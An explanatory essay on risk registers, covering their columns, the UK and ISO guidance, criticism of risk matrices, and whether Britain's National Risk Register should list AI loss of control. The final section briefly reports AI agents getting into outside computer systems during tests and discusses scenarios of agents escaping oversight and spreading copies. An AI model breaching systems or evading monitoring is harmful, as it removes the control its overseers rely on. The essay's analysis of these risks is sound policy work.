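# The Risk Register: Its Uses, Its Critics and Registers of AI Risks

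## What a risk register is and the case for keeping one

A risk register is a maintained table of identified risks, in which each risk has an owner, a likelihood, an impact and controls. Government departments, companies and project teams keep registers, often in a spreadsheet, and review them at intervals to check that the entries still hold. The register is the written part of the wider work of risk management, which involves working out what could go wrong, judging how much it matters, deciding what to do about it and checking that somebody did it. The two main authorities on the subject are the Orange Book, the British government's guidance on risk, which began as a Treasury paper in 2001, and ISO 31000, a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

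### The columns

HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2004) gives a simple example of a risk register. The objective is to travel from A to B in time for an important meeting, and one risk is missing the train. With no precautions, impact and likelihood are both high. The control is to catch an earlier train, which reduces the likelihood to low but leaves the impact high, since missing the meeting would be just as damaging. The risk's owner is "M.Y. Self". Another risk is severe weather. The traveller cannot control it, so its ratings don't change, and "A.N. Other" has until August to install telephone conferencing as a fallback. Registers today have much the same columns, usually with a review date added.

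The risk itself is the hardest entry to write. A full statement has a cause, an event and a consequence. In an example from the current edition of the UK Government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, poor management of supplier relationships (cause) leads to a failure to plan for a supplier's collapse (event), which leads to a breakdown in service (consequence). Both editions warn against stating only the consequence, as in "being late and missing the meeting", or simply negating the objective, as in "failure to get from A to B on time". Neither wording suggests what to do, whereas "missing the train" suggests leaving earlier.

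The risk owner is the named person or body accountable for managing a particular risk. HM Treasury advised that the owner should have enough authority to make sure the work gets done, though someone else may do it.

The register then has two ratings with the controls between them. Inherent risk is the level before controls, and residual risk is the level that remains after them. HM Treasury gave two reasons for rating inherent risk even when controls are already in place. An organisation that knows only its residual risk does not know how exposed it would be if a control failed. It also cannot tell whether it is paying for controls on a risk that was tolerable to begin with. The Treasury's definition of residual risk assumes that the controls work, so the rating is unverified if nobody has tested them.

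Some controls prevent the event, such as having one person order goods and another authorise the payment. Others direct behaviour (a rule on protective clothing), detect a loss (a stock check) or help to recover it (a contract term that allows a department to reclaim an overpayment). If the residual risk is still too high, the "further action" column gives the next step and its date. The traditional choices are to tolerate the risk, treat it with more controls, transfer it to an insurer or contractor, or terminate the activity. If a department contracts out a service, its reputation will generally still suffer if the service fails. The last entry is a review date, which is needed because likelihoods change and controls become less effective.

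### Matrix, score and appetite

A risk matrix is a grid that places risks by likelihood and impact, often with traffic-light colours to show priority. HM Treasury regarded three levels on each axis as the minimum and noted that many organisations use five. The same event may end in a nuisance or a disaster, so people have to decide which outcome they are rating before they can place a risk on the grid. The UK Government advises rating the worst case that is still credible.

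The risk score combines the two ratings into a single number, usually by multiplying them. On a five-by-five grid the scores run from 1 to 25, and the 25 cells yield only 14 different values. A score of 4 can belong to a likely event with negligible impact or to a rare event with major impact. Multiplying the ratings is quick and produces a ranking, though critics dispute whether such ratings should be multiplied at all.

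Managers cannot decide from a ranking alone when to stop treating risks. They also need to know the organisation's risk appetite, the level of risk with which it aims to operate. In HM Treasury's view, the absolute size of a risk matters less than its distance from what the organisation can tolerate. The Treasury recommended that boards express appetite as boundaries, in the same terms as the risk ratings, and set a limit for each tier of management. When a risk nears a tier's limit, managers refer it to the next tier up, which either deals with the risk itself or allows the tier below to carry more.

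### What the two authorities require

The 2004 Orange Book was advice. It set no standard for government bodies and left them free to adopt one from elsewhere, but it was practical, with a filled-in table, a glossary that defined inherent and residual risk, and a chapter on risk appetite. The edition that the UK Government updated in June 2025 is less detailed, but its five main principles are mandatory for departments and their arm's-length bodies on a "comply or explain" basis. Each body must either disclose in its annual governance statement that it complies or give its reasons for departing from the principles. Each body decides how to comply. The text has no model register and mentions registers only in passing, in a list of tips on planning assurance work, where the drafters assume that departments already have them.

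Most of what a register would hold appears in the 2025 edition, but in its supporting principles, which are advisory. Under these principles, officials should assess likelihood and consequence against common criteria. For each treatment, they should record the reasons for choosing it, the people accountable, the resources, the measures of success and the completion date. A department could do all of this without a document called a risk register, but its records would be very similar to one.

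ISO takes the same line and does not require a risk register. Its *Risk management* (2018), the current text of ISO 31000, consists of guidelines and never mentions one. ISO asks organisations to identify risk owners, document the risk that remains after treatment, and record and report the process "through appropriate mechanisms". ISO's current vocabulary, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), has entries for risk owner, risk appetite and residual risk, but none for risk register or inherent risk. A companion standard on assessment techniques, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Risk management*, does include registers by name, alongside matrices and several dozen other methods. A committee is now revising ISO 31000 for a third edition.

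### One row, worked through

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public bodies that build, buy or use AI systems, gives more exact instructions. It puts the Orange Book's section on risk processes into practice and includes a workbook for recording risks. A team may use its existing register instead if that register tracks risks, mitigations and owners well enough. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The likelihood bands are under 5%, 5–20%, 20–50%, 50–80% and over 80%.

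The row below is invented. A department runs a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The chatbot's source pages lag behind a change in the rules (cause), it gives claimants wrong advice on their entitlement (event), and people lose money and complaints rise by 2–4% over the year (consequence) |
| Owner | Head of the benefits advice service |
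| Inherent rating | Likelihood 4 × impact 3 = 12 |
| Controls | Weekly test on questions with known answers; a human adviser confirms any answer about eligibility; a procedure for switching the chatbot off |
| Residual rating | Likelihood 2 × impact 3 = 6 |
| Appetite threshold | 8 |
| Further action | None while the score is 8 or below |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the benefit rules or the model change |

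The team spends most of its effort deciding what to rate. A chatbot that handles thousands of questions will almost certainly get at least one wrong, so "the chatbot gives a wrong answer" would score 5 for likelihood whatever the controls. The team therefore rates the risk of enough wrong advice to raise complaints by 2 to 4%. That increase is one of the toolkit's marks for a moderate impact, which scores 3. The toolkit's likelihood bands don't specify a time period, so the team chooses a year. It puts the chance at between 50 and 80%, which scores 4. If the impact scores had differed, say 3 for complaints and 4 for money lost, the team could have weighted them or used the higher one.

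The controls follow the toolkit's suggestions for systems with poor accuracy. They reduce the likelihood to the 5–20% band but do not change the impact, because wrong advice on that scale would hurt claimants just as much. The toolkit also suggests warning users that they rely on the output at their own risk, which the UK Government classes as "transference". The invented department leaves this warning out of the calculation. The warning moves the loss onto the claimant, and it is hard to see why that should lower the department's score.

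The department set the threshold of 8 itself. The toolkit describes five levels of appetite, from "averse" to "eager", entirely in words. A "cautious" department, for instance, accepts projects where there is little chance of anyone contesting a decision. The UK Government describes setting the appetite as the most challenging part of the exercise and wants a departmental board to sign it off. Once the threshold is a number, a change in the row's score can trigger action. Suppose the weekly test results get worse and the owner raises the likelihood to 3. The score becomes 9, which is above the threshold, and the owner must add a control, withdraw the chatbot or ask the board to accept the higher risk.

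### A published register

Many registers stay internal, but Ireland's state audit office publishes a summary of its register. The Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Corporate Risk Register* (2026), dated July, plots sixteen residual risks on a five-by-five map, with the change since the previous quarter in brackets. The highest occupied cell, impact 4 and likelihood 3, holds three risks, one more than in the spring. The office's risk committee rated none of the residual risks as high. It ranked the danger of not delivering the programme of performance audits first, because the post of Director of Audit was vacant. An insufficient budget allocation came second and a cyber or data breach third.

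A reader can learn from that one page what worries the office most, why, and whether things are getting worse. The page lists no owners or controls, so an outsider cannot tell who is supposed to fill the vacancy or by when. The likelihood scale also differs from the British one. A 3 in Dublin means "more likely than not", while a 3 in the British toolkit means 20–50%. An event with a 60% chance would score 3 in Dublin and 4 on the British scale, so scores from different registers are comparable only if their scales match.

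### The case for keeping one

Defenders of risk registers argue from administrative experience. The official guidance contains no figures comparing organisations that keep registers with those that do not, so their case must be judged on its reasoning.

Part of the case for keeping a register is that money and attention are limited. A department may face a fraud, a flood in its data centre and a shortage of lawyers in the same year, and it has to decide which to deal with first. The UK Government holds that it is impossible to compare risks across an organisation or add them up without some common standard. Even a crude shared scale obliges people to argue for the priority of each risk in the same terms. A register can also free resources, since managers may find that they are spending heavily on a risk already well within the organisation's risk appetite. It also shows where risks accumulate.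 The Government Finance Function's *Good Practice Guide* (2021), written for officials who report on risk, describes risks that look manageable individually but need senior attention when combined. These benefits all depend on the ratings being roughly right.

A register also preserves the reasons for past decisions. HM Treasury listed capturing the reasons for decisions about what is and is not tolerable as one purpose of documentation. The benefit is most obvious when staff leave. A new head of service who inherits the chatbot row can see why a human adviser confirms answers about eligibility, and is less likely to cut that post to save money. The Government Finance Function likewise wants each report to build on the one before, in a continuous narrative. This works only if people write the reasons down, because a score such as "4 × 3" preserves very little of them on its own.

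A risk register also gives boards and auditors specific entries to challenge. It is much easier to ask why a likelihood score fell from 4 to 2 when the control is only half built than to dispute a manager's general assurance that risks are under control. The UK Government expects boards to see the assumptions behind the information they receive, so that they can dispute them, and to hold "deep dive" reviews of the principal risks with the responsible managers present. The Government Finance Function says risk teams should report to the people who oversee them at least once a quarter. An audit committee that meets only a few times a year would struggle to do its job without a written record.

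Of the arguments for keeping a register, the one from accountability depends least on accurate scores. ISO states that everyone in an organisation has responsibility for managing risk, which is true but on its own leaves nobody in particular answerable when a risk comes about. A register lists one owner for each risk and one date for each promised action, so the board knows whom to ask if the date passes and nothing has happened. That holds even if a likelihood scored as 4 should have been a 3, so showing that the scores are unreliable does not show that the register is useless. The owner does need real power, however. If the head of the benefits advice service could not switch the chatbot off, the Treasury's 2004 advice would assign the risk to somebody who could.

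## Objections: unreliable scores and box-ticking

There are two main objections to risk registers. Mathematicians and engineers say that the scores mislead, because multiplying two ratings can put risks in the wrong order, which could lead a team to work on the wrong risk. Scholars of management and accounting say that keeping the register turns into a ritual, in which people fill in the columns to protect themselves and do little about the risks. A register can have either problem without the other.

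### How a score can reverse the order

The best-known criticism of scoring is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008). It showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that the bands are coarse. On the likelihood scale in the British AI toolkit, chances of 21% and 49% both score 3, so two risks can get the same score even though one is more than twice as likely as the other.

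A reversal is worse than a tie because it gives the wrong answer rather than just losing information. Suppose a team uses the same likelihood scale and an impact of 4 means a loss of £1m to £10m.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 21% (scores 3) | 79% (scores 4) |
| Loss if it happens | £9m (scores 4) | £1.1m (scores 4) |
| Risk score | 12 | 16 |
| Expected loss | £1.89m | £0.87m |

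The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss, or what the risk would cost on average over many repetitions. A manager who starts with the highest score will deal with B first, although A is more than twice as costly on average, and this happens even when the form is filled in correctly. These figures lie close to the edges of their bands, but less extreme ones have the same effect. A 40% chance of losing £6m scores 12 and a 60% chance of losing £3m scores 16, but the first has the larger expected loss (£2.4m against £1.8m).

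Better bands would not fix this. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains why. On a graph of likelihood against impact, all the risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve. A 50% chance of losing £2m, a 25% chance of losing £4m and a 10% chance of losing £10m are all on the £1m curve. The cells of a matrix have straight sides, so the curve cuts through some of them, and those cells contain risks with expected losses both above and below £1m.

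Cox therefore set a weaker condition, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Even this rules out many matrices in use, because no red cell can share an edge with a green cell or lie in the lowest band of either scale. Cox also required that a small change in a risk should not move it straight from green to red, and that equal risks should get the same colour as far as possible. Under all three conditions, a three-by-three grid in three colours can have only one pattern, with green for the lowest band of each scale, red for the top corner and yellow for the rest. A catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band has to be green, which many boards would find hard to accept.

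Multiplying the ratings is also a problem. The ratings from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, on which a 4 is worse than a 2 but not twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication is undefined on such a scale, so a product of 6 has no meaning beyond the labels that went into it. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the one-ounce spill would count as negligible and be rated a medium risk, while the ten-pound spill would be rated high. The "medium" leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the "high" one.

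### Worse than a coin toss

Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain the reasoning in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* A simple matrix scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and splits each scale in half, which gives four cells. A risk is low if both scores fall in the lower half, high if both fall in the upper half, and medium otherwise. If likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, a risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low, and one with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 is rated medium. Yet the product of likelihood and impact is 0.14 for the first and only 0.065 for the second. The same reversal occurs for every pair of low and medium risks that meets this condition, so using the matrix to pick the larger risk would always give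 the wrong answer, which is worse than tossing a coin.

This pattern is probably common because, as Vatanpour and colleagues note, organisations have already worked to make serious accidents rare, so the remaining risks are mostly frequent nuisances and rare disasters.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much the problem matters in practice by placing twelve hazards of blood transfusion in Canada, from HIV to bacterial contamination, on a matrix adapted from the National Health Service. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. The matrix still put the real hazards in the right categories, with every medium risk larger than every low one, although the low category included risks that differed a thousandfold. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of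 these were rated medium although their risk was smaller than that of a real virus rated low. The flaw is therefore real, but it did no harm in this case. This is only one set of data, and the severity figures were the researchers' own judgements.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel searched a database of oil and gas papers and found 30 that promoted risk matrices as best practice and included a distinct example. According to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the study in the industry magazine JPT, the matrices in most of the 30 papers were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. One scale treated every loss above $20 million as "catastrophic", so a loss just over $20 million would get the same rating as a $50 billion one, roughly what the blowout at the Macondo oil well cost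 BP.

The three researchers also found that arbitrary choices, such as small changes to the bands or the direction of the numbering, could reorder the risks. Twenty-five of the papers gave the worst outcomes the highest numbers and five gave them the lowest. Suppose 5 is the worst rating, and one risk is rated 3 and 3 while another is rated 5 and 1. Multiplying the ratings gives scores of 9 and 5, so the first risk takes priority. If the team reverses the numbering so that 1 is worst, the scores are still 9 and 5, but the second risk takes priority because lower scores are now more serious.

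### Hubbard's alternative

Douglas Hubbard, who wrote the *How to Measure Anything* books, would replace the scores with probabilities and ranges of loss. As Krisper describes the procedure, the team estimates how likely each risk is and how much it might cost, giving a range where it is unsure. A computer then simulates a year thousands of times. In each run it determines at random whether each event happens, draws a loss from the range for each one that does, and adds up the losses. The result is a loss exceedance curve, a graph of the chance of losing more than any given amount.

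If risks A and B are independent and their losses are fixed, their combined risk can be calculated by hand. There is an 83% chance of losing more than £1m in the year, a 21% chance of losing more than £5m and a 17% chance of losing more than £10m, which happens only if both events occur. A board can set its risk appetite in the same terms. If it will accept no more than a 10% chance of losing over £10m, the 17% figure shows that it has to act. The scores of 12 and 16 cannot be combined into a comparable measure. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists this among the limitations of matrices.

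Another advantage of probabilities is that people can check them. If events that a team puts at 20% happen half the time, the team has been too optimistic and can adjust. Hubbard wants teams to get this feedback regularly. It would help scoring methods too. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple scoring models can beat intuition when somebody checks their predictions against reality, and criticises many organisations for never checking.

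### Do scores only open a discussion?

Defenders of matrices reply that no sensible board treats a score as a measurement. They say its purpose is to get people talking, and that many risks lack the data for anything more precise. Vatanpour and colleagues take a similar position. They think that building a matrix can make staff reflect on what might go wrong and how ready they are for it, and they offer no alternative for risks of unknown frequency and severity. They think the results should inform a decision but not drive it. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* adds that non-specialists easily understand a coloured grid.

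Cranfield University's *Bridging the risk gap* describes a "Lure of the Measurable", in which managers focus on the risks they can easily count. On average, this led them to ignore 18% of the key risks they had not already missed for other reasons. Requiring a probability and a sum of money for every row of a register could make this worse.

Cox had anticipated the argument about discussion. In a passage that the publisher Wolters Kluwer reprints, he wrote that the belief that matrices at least direct attention to the worst problems "is not necessarily justified". Whether he is right depends on how a board uses the scores. If its members discuss every risk, the reversal of A and B does little harm, because somebody will notice the £9m. But a large organisation has too many risks for that, and one of the main reasons for having scores is to decide which risks the board sees. With a threshold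 of 15, B goes to the board and A does not, so the board never has the discussion that might have corrected the error.

The argument about missing data is better, but it doesn't justify the multiplied score. A team that rates a likelihood at 3 on the toolkit's scale has already claimed that the chance is between 20% and 50%. Without any more data, it could write down that range, or a wider one, and do the same for the loss. For an event with no precedent, a realistic range may run from almost zero to almost certain, and a simulation would then only restate the team's guesses with false precision. The UK government's *Management of Risk in Government* (2017) recommends registers mainly for internal risks such as fraud. For large external shocks, it advises departments to concentrate on resilience, partly because likelihood is so hard to assess. There may be hundreds of such events, each very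 unlikely, but the chance that one of them will happen this year is not low, and nobody can predict which.

A team that wants to keep its grid can reduce the errors by using logarithmic scales, as Levine proposed. If each band covers values ten times as large as the band below, and the team adds the two ratings instead of multiplying them, any two risks whose scores differ by 2 or more will be in the right order. This works only if no band is open-ended, so the top one cannot be "over £10m". Cox's own advice was milder than his reputation suggests. He recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

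### Managing blame

The objection that risk registers are a box-ticking ritual would apply even if every score were right. Its most influential version comes from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished primary risks from secondary ones. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation as a result. Power argued that since the mid-1990s organisations of all kinds had put more and more of their effort into managing secondary risk, meaning their own exposure to blame.

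In Power's account, this happens without anybody behaving badly. After a scandal, politicians and regulators demand better internal controls. Auditors can only check controls that are documented, so staff have to produce the documents. Staff then face the new risk of being caught departing from the procedure, and avoiding that risk takes time they could have used to work on the original problem. Power gives the example of student references, which universities have made blander and less informative over the years. Employers therefore value them less and hire consultants to vet applicants instead.

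Power was writing about risk management in general, but the argument applies in particular to the "owner" column of a register. A board can use that column to find someone to blame as well as someone to ask. An owner who expects blame has good reason to word the risk vaguely, list as many controls as possible and pass the risk up to a committee. The disclaimer for chatbot users, for example, is a control that mainly protects the department.

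Power's evidence is loose. He started from what he called an impressionistic review of 20 years of accountancy magazines, and he did not measure how much time people spend avoiding blame. He also conceded that an organisation whose main asset is its reputation may be right to protect it.

In *MIS and Illusions of Control*, a discussion paper on management information systems, Helga Drummond (2011) made the related argument that managers mistake the register for the reality. A high-level register lists only some of an organisation's risks but stands for all of them. A board that sees a dozen rows, each with an owner and a set of controls, may therefore conclude that the organisation's risks are being managed. Drummond drew on sociology and psychology to explain why diligent use of a register, which in theory should almost eliminate unpleasant surprises, might in practice produce only an illusion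 of control.

An older case study, Drummond's *The Politics of Risk* (1996), concerns risk analysis more broadly. It examined Taurus, an £80 million IT venture that failed, and concluded that the balance of power between the decision makers ultimately determined which risks they accepted. Techniques such as risk analysis may have made matters worse by making people feel in control and encouraging them to commit themselves further. A single failure cannot show how often this happens, or whether Taurus would have done better without the analysis.

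The 2011 paper drew several commentaries. Budzier (2011), in *The Risk of Risk Registers*, argued that managing risk means managing discourse, not tools. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, defended registers as an effective tool and attributed their problems to poor implementation. Liu's view suggests that better procedures and training should help, while Budzier's suggests that a new template will change little unless people can also speak openly about what worries them.

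### What the National Audit Office found

The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, described some of the same symptoms in *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (December 2023). The report is a guide to good practice, not an audit of registers. It draws on the office's earlier reports and on 27 interviews, 18 with senior officials and risk specialists in public bodies and nine with outside experts.

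The interviewees said that departments now understood risk better, but that it was still not central to their decisions. Policy, operations and risk teams could work in isolation. The office's own work had shown that risk assessments do not always feed into funding decisions. The guide also described a "common failing", in which organisations report risks for long periods with little change and act only when things get worse or the event happens. That is a fair description of box-ticking, though the guide does not estimate how common it is.

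These findings only partly support Power. Interviewees mentioned a blame culture that makes people overcautious or unresponsive. But they also said that too little accountability made it harder to be sure that anyone was taking the right action, which suggests that some risks need someone more clearly responsible for them. An earlier National Audit Office report on border controls during the pandemic fits Drummond's argument better. Departments had entered the risks of their own border programmes in their registers, but the government had no single assessment of all the risks to the system, a gap that would have remained even if every department had kept its register perfectly.

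### The reply: a fault of use

Defenders answer that these are faults in how people use registers, and that outside challenge and a firm link to money and decisions can fix them. The National Audit Office, which takes this view, regards registers as central to reporting risk in government and wants them to be "living documents". The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, for example, now uses reference class forecasting, checking its estimates against how similar projects turned out. It reported greater confidence that its forecasts were becoming less optimistic. The UK government's 2017 framework suggests that boards should ask every quarter how they know that the risk picture is changing and that staff have carried out the promised actions. If a board does ask, the owner of an entry that has not changed for two years will have to explain why.

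The link to decisions is harder to achieve, but there are examples. In 2020 the tax authority, HMRC, designed the scheme that paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic. Officials listed 42 possible controls against fraud and error and had 24 of them in place when the scheme opened. They assumed that 5% to 10% of payments would be wrong, which by September meant £2 billion to £3.9 billion. They had weighed the risk of wrong payments against the harm of paying people late. The list of controls was useful because officials had to choose from it before a deadline.

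More challenge is a limited cure because it generally means more papers and meetings, the growth of process that worried Power. His own remedy was similar in spirit, an "intelligent" risk management in which organisations question their own controls and do not punish honest mistakes, but he doubted that it was rational for any organisation to make the change alone. Infrequent review is another limit. AB magazine's *Keeping risk registers relevant* notes that organisations typically review their registers once or twice a year, which suits slow-moving risks such as a change in regulation, but a fault in a restaurant's chiller can become a food-safety incident before the end of the shift.

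There is little evidence that registers improve results. Cox found in 2008 that hardly any research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices lead to better decisions, and JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find a published scientific study showing that they do. The evidence for the register as a whole is slightly better. In 2002 the project management researcher Cooke-Davies found that an adequately maintained, visible risk register was one of the key factors in project success. But this is an association, and competent teams probably both keep better registers and run better projects. Researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without a register to separate its effect from the team's competence. Kutsch and Hall warned in 2010 that registers risk becoming a tick-box exercise when the people who own and contribute to them have no real ability to influence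 the risks.

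## Does AI belong on a national risk register? The UK's answer

The UK government has published a National Risk Register since 2008 to help businesses, charities and local planners prepare for emergencies such as pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. It lists these large external shocks even though the government finds their likelihood hard to assess. The register has included AI since 2023, but as a long-term problem rather than an emergency that could begin on a particular day. The dispute is over loss of control, when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. This dispute became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got into outside computer systems during tests.

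### From a classified assessment to a public grid

The UK government published the current edition of its register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious risks to the country. According to the Cabinet Office in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the lead government department responsible for each risk works with experts on a reasonable worst-case scenario for the entry. This is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

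The department then rates the scenario. According to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), central officials send out a spreadsheet with the same impact questions for every risk, whether it is a flood or a terrorist attack. A panel of specialists with an independent chair then reviews the result.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the scales for likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, so the scale separates rare events far better than the one in the government's AI toolkit, where everything under 5% scores 1. Planners estimate the chance over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats can change much faster. For impact, they consider human welfare, essential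 services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall rating, which runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

The top impact level has no upper limit, which matters most for extreme risks. In the 2026 edition, a pandemic that causes symptoms in up to half the population shares a cell with a failure of the water infrastructure, and the grid doesn't show which would be worse, or by how much. Suppose one event has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people, another has a 0.1% chance of killing 20 million, and planners rate both as catastrophic. The rarer event would kill a hundred times as many people on average (20,000 against 200), yet it sits three levels lower for likelihood and no higher for impact. The lack of an upper limit also rules out the logarithmic fix that Levine proposed.

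The worst-case method leaves out the most extreme scenarios before anyone rates the risk. Planners can still prepare usefully for floods without considering the most extreme one. But people worry about loss of control mainly because of its extreme outcomes, and a planner who set those aside might be left with something like an ordinary IT failure.

The government's partial answer is that the register is for planning, not prediction. It helps planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services. A backup generator helps a hospital whether a storm or a hacker cut the power, and wherever the register's matrix places either risk.

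### Two rounds of criticism

In 2021 the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* criticised the UK government for secrecy about its assessments and for concentrating on immediate crises. The 2023 edition of the register disclosed much more of the classified assessment than earlier editions had, and the government now describes its approach as "transparent by default".

The government still does not publish some highly sensitive risks, and it publishes others late. A UK Parliament briefing on police resilience described a cyber attack on the police as a new risk in the classified assessment that was "not yet in the public version". The government added this risk to the public register in July 2026. A risk missing from the public register may therefore be in the classified assessment.

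The Covid-19 Inquiry made a more basic criticism in its first report, in July 2024, finding that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It wanted planners to stop relying on a single scenario for each risk. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the old worst case was based on influenza and says that planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government has also run its largest national pandemic exercise. Since the report, it has published a formal response and an update to the register, both in January 2025, and a new analysis of long-term risks that July.

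These changes correct the error about influenza more fully than the habit of planning for a single scenario that led to it. The Cabinet Office still describes the register as setting out one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. A department could again prepare carefully for one version of an emergency and face a different one. This is a particular danger with AI, which changes between editions of the register.

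### AI as a chronic risk

The government added AI to the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported at the time that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to it. Both that edition and the next, in 2025, treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that causes harm over years, rather than an acute risk, which is a discrete event that needs an emergency response.

The UK government published a separate analysis of chronic risks in July 2025. The *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 risks in seven themes, from security to the economy. It lists the "use and capability" of AI under technology and cyber security, alongside reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. The assessors use a different method from the one for acute risks because a gradual change doesn't happen on a single date or have a short peak to plan for.

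Much of what worries officials about AI does fit this category. Emergency teams cannot respond to a slow decline in social trust, for example. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office listed risks to social trust, jobs and the economy, and warned that deepfakes could divide communities.

The 2026 edition also treats AI as something that makes acute risks worse. The owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI and climate change aggravate it. Cyber attacks are the main example, because AI can automate them and allow less skilled people to carry them out. The edition has 95 entries: 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) lists cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems among the edition's seven new risks.

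A cyber attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline in late November soon gave this approach some support. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw evidence of AI assistance in the attack. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A planner who had taken AI into account when rating cyber attacks would have been better prepared.

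But that approach assumes a human attacker who uses AI as a tool, and a loss of control over AI may involve no attacker. None of the new entries the government named in July covers loss of control, and it isn't on the guide's list of the most significant risks.

### The other register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept a separate AI Risk Register, which covered the whole range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next edition of the national register would include those scenarios.

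Ministers originally promised to let outsiders see such a register from spring 2024. It is unclear whether the government has published it. Officials have evidently written scenarios for loss of control, but hospitals and power companies cannot plan for scenarios they have not seen, and outside experts cannot challenge the assumptions. It may be reasonable to keep parts of the register secret, since a detailed account of how AI agents could evade monitoring might help someone build such agents. The government handles the same problem for terrorism by publishing a general scenario in the National Risk Register and keeping the details classified.

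It is also unclear who owns the AI Risk Register now. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, some of its work went to an enlarged business department and some to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from the Cabinet Office. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* quoted a technology executive who welcomed Narayan's direct access to cabinet decisions. A minister with a cabinet seat may well have more power over AI risks than a junior minister in DSIT did. But three departments now have a plausible claim to the register, and somebody has to be able to say which one would be responsible for an overdue action.

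### What an acute entry would add

The main argument for an acute entry is that it would make a lead department responsible for the risk. That department would have to write a scenario, estimate the effects on hospitals and utilities, submit its work to an independent panel, and plan the response and recovery. Another parliamentary question, in February 2026, was about what coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control. Answering in March, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Research on how such a failure might occur is necessary, but it does not establish who would order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

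Opponents can reply that the country would experience a loss of control over AI as a power cut, a cyber attack or a failure of data infrastructure, all of which already have entries in the register. They can argue that planning for shared consequences therefore covers AI without a speculative new scenario. This is right about the damage itself, since a town without water needs tankers whatever the cause.

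It works less well for stopping the cause. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to, and that responding will require new expertise. Engineers can repair a storm-damaged power station while the storm moves away, but if AI agents caused the damage and are still running, responders also have to find every copy and cut off its access during the repair. Existing plans for power cuts are unlikely to cover that.

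A single official scenario could also narrow people's thinking, as the influenza scenario did. A department might plan for one model that escapes from a laboratory and then face thousands of ordinary commercial agents that interfere with one another. The department would need several scenarios, chosen for the different responses they require. This would be extra work for the risk's owner, but it does not justify leaving AI off the register.

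### The missing likelihood

Likelihood is much harder to estimate. Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from centuries of floods, and even for an unknown disease they can draw on a long history of pandemics. But no loss of control over AI has ever happened on a national scale, and expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary too widely to make up for the missing record.

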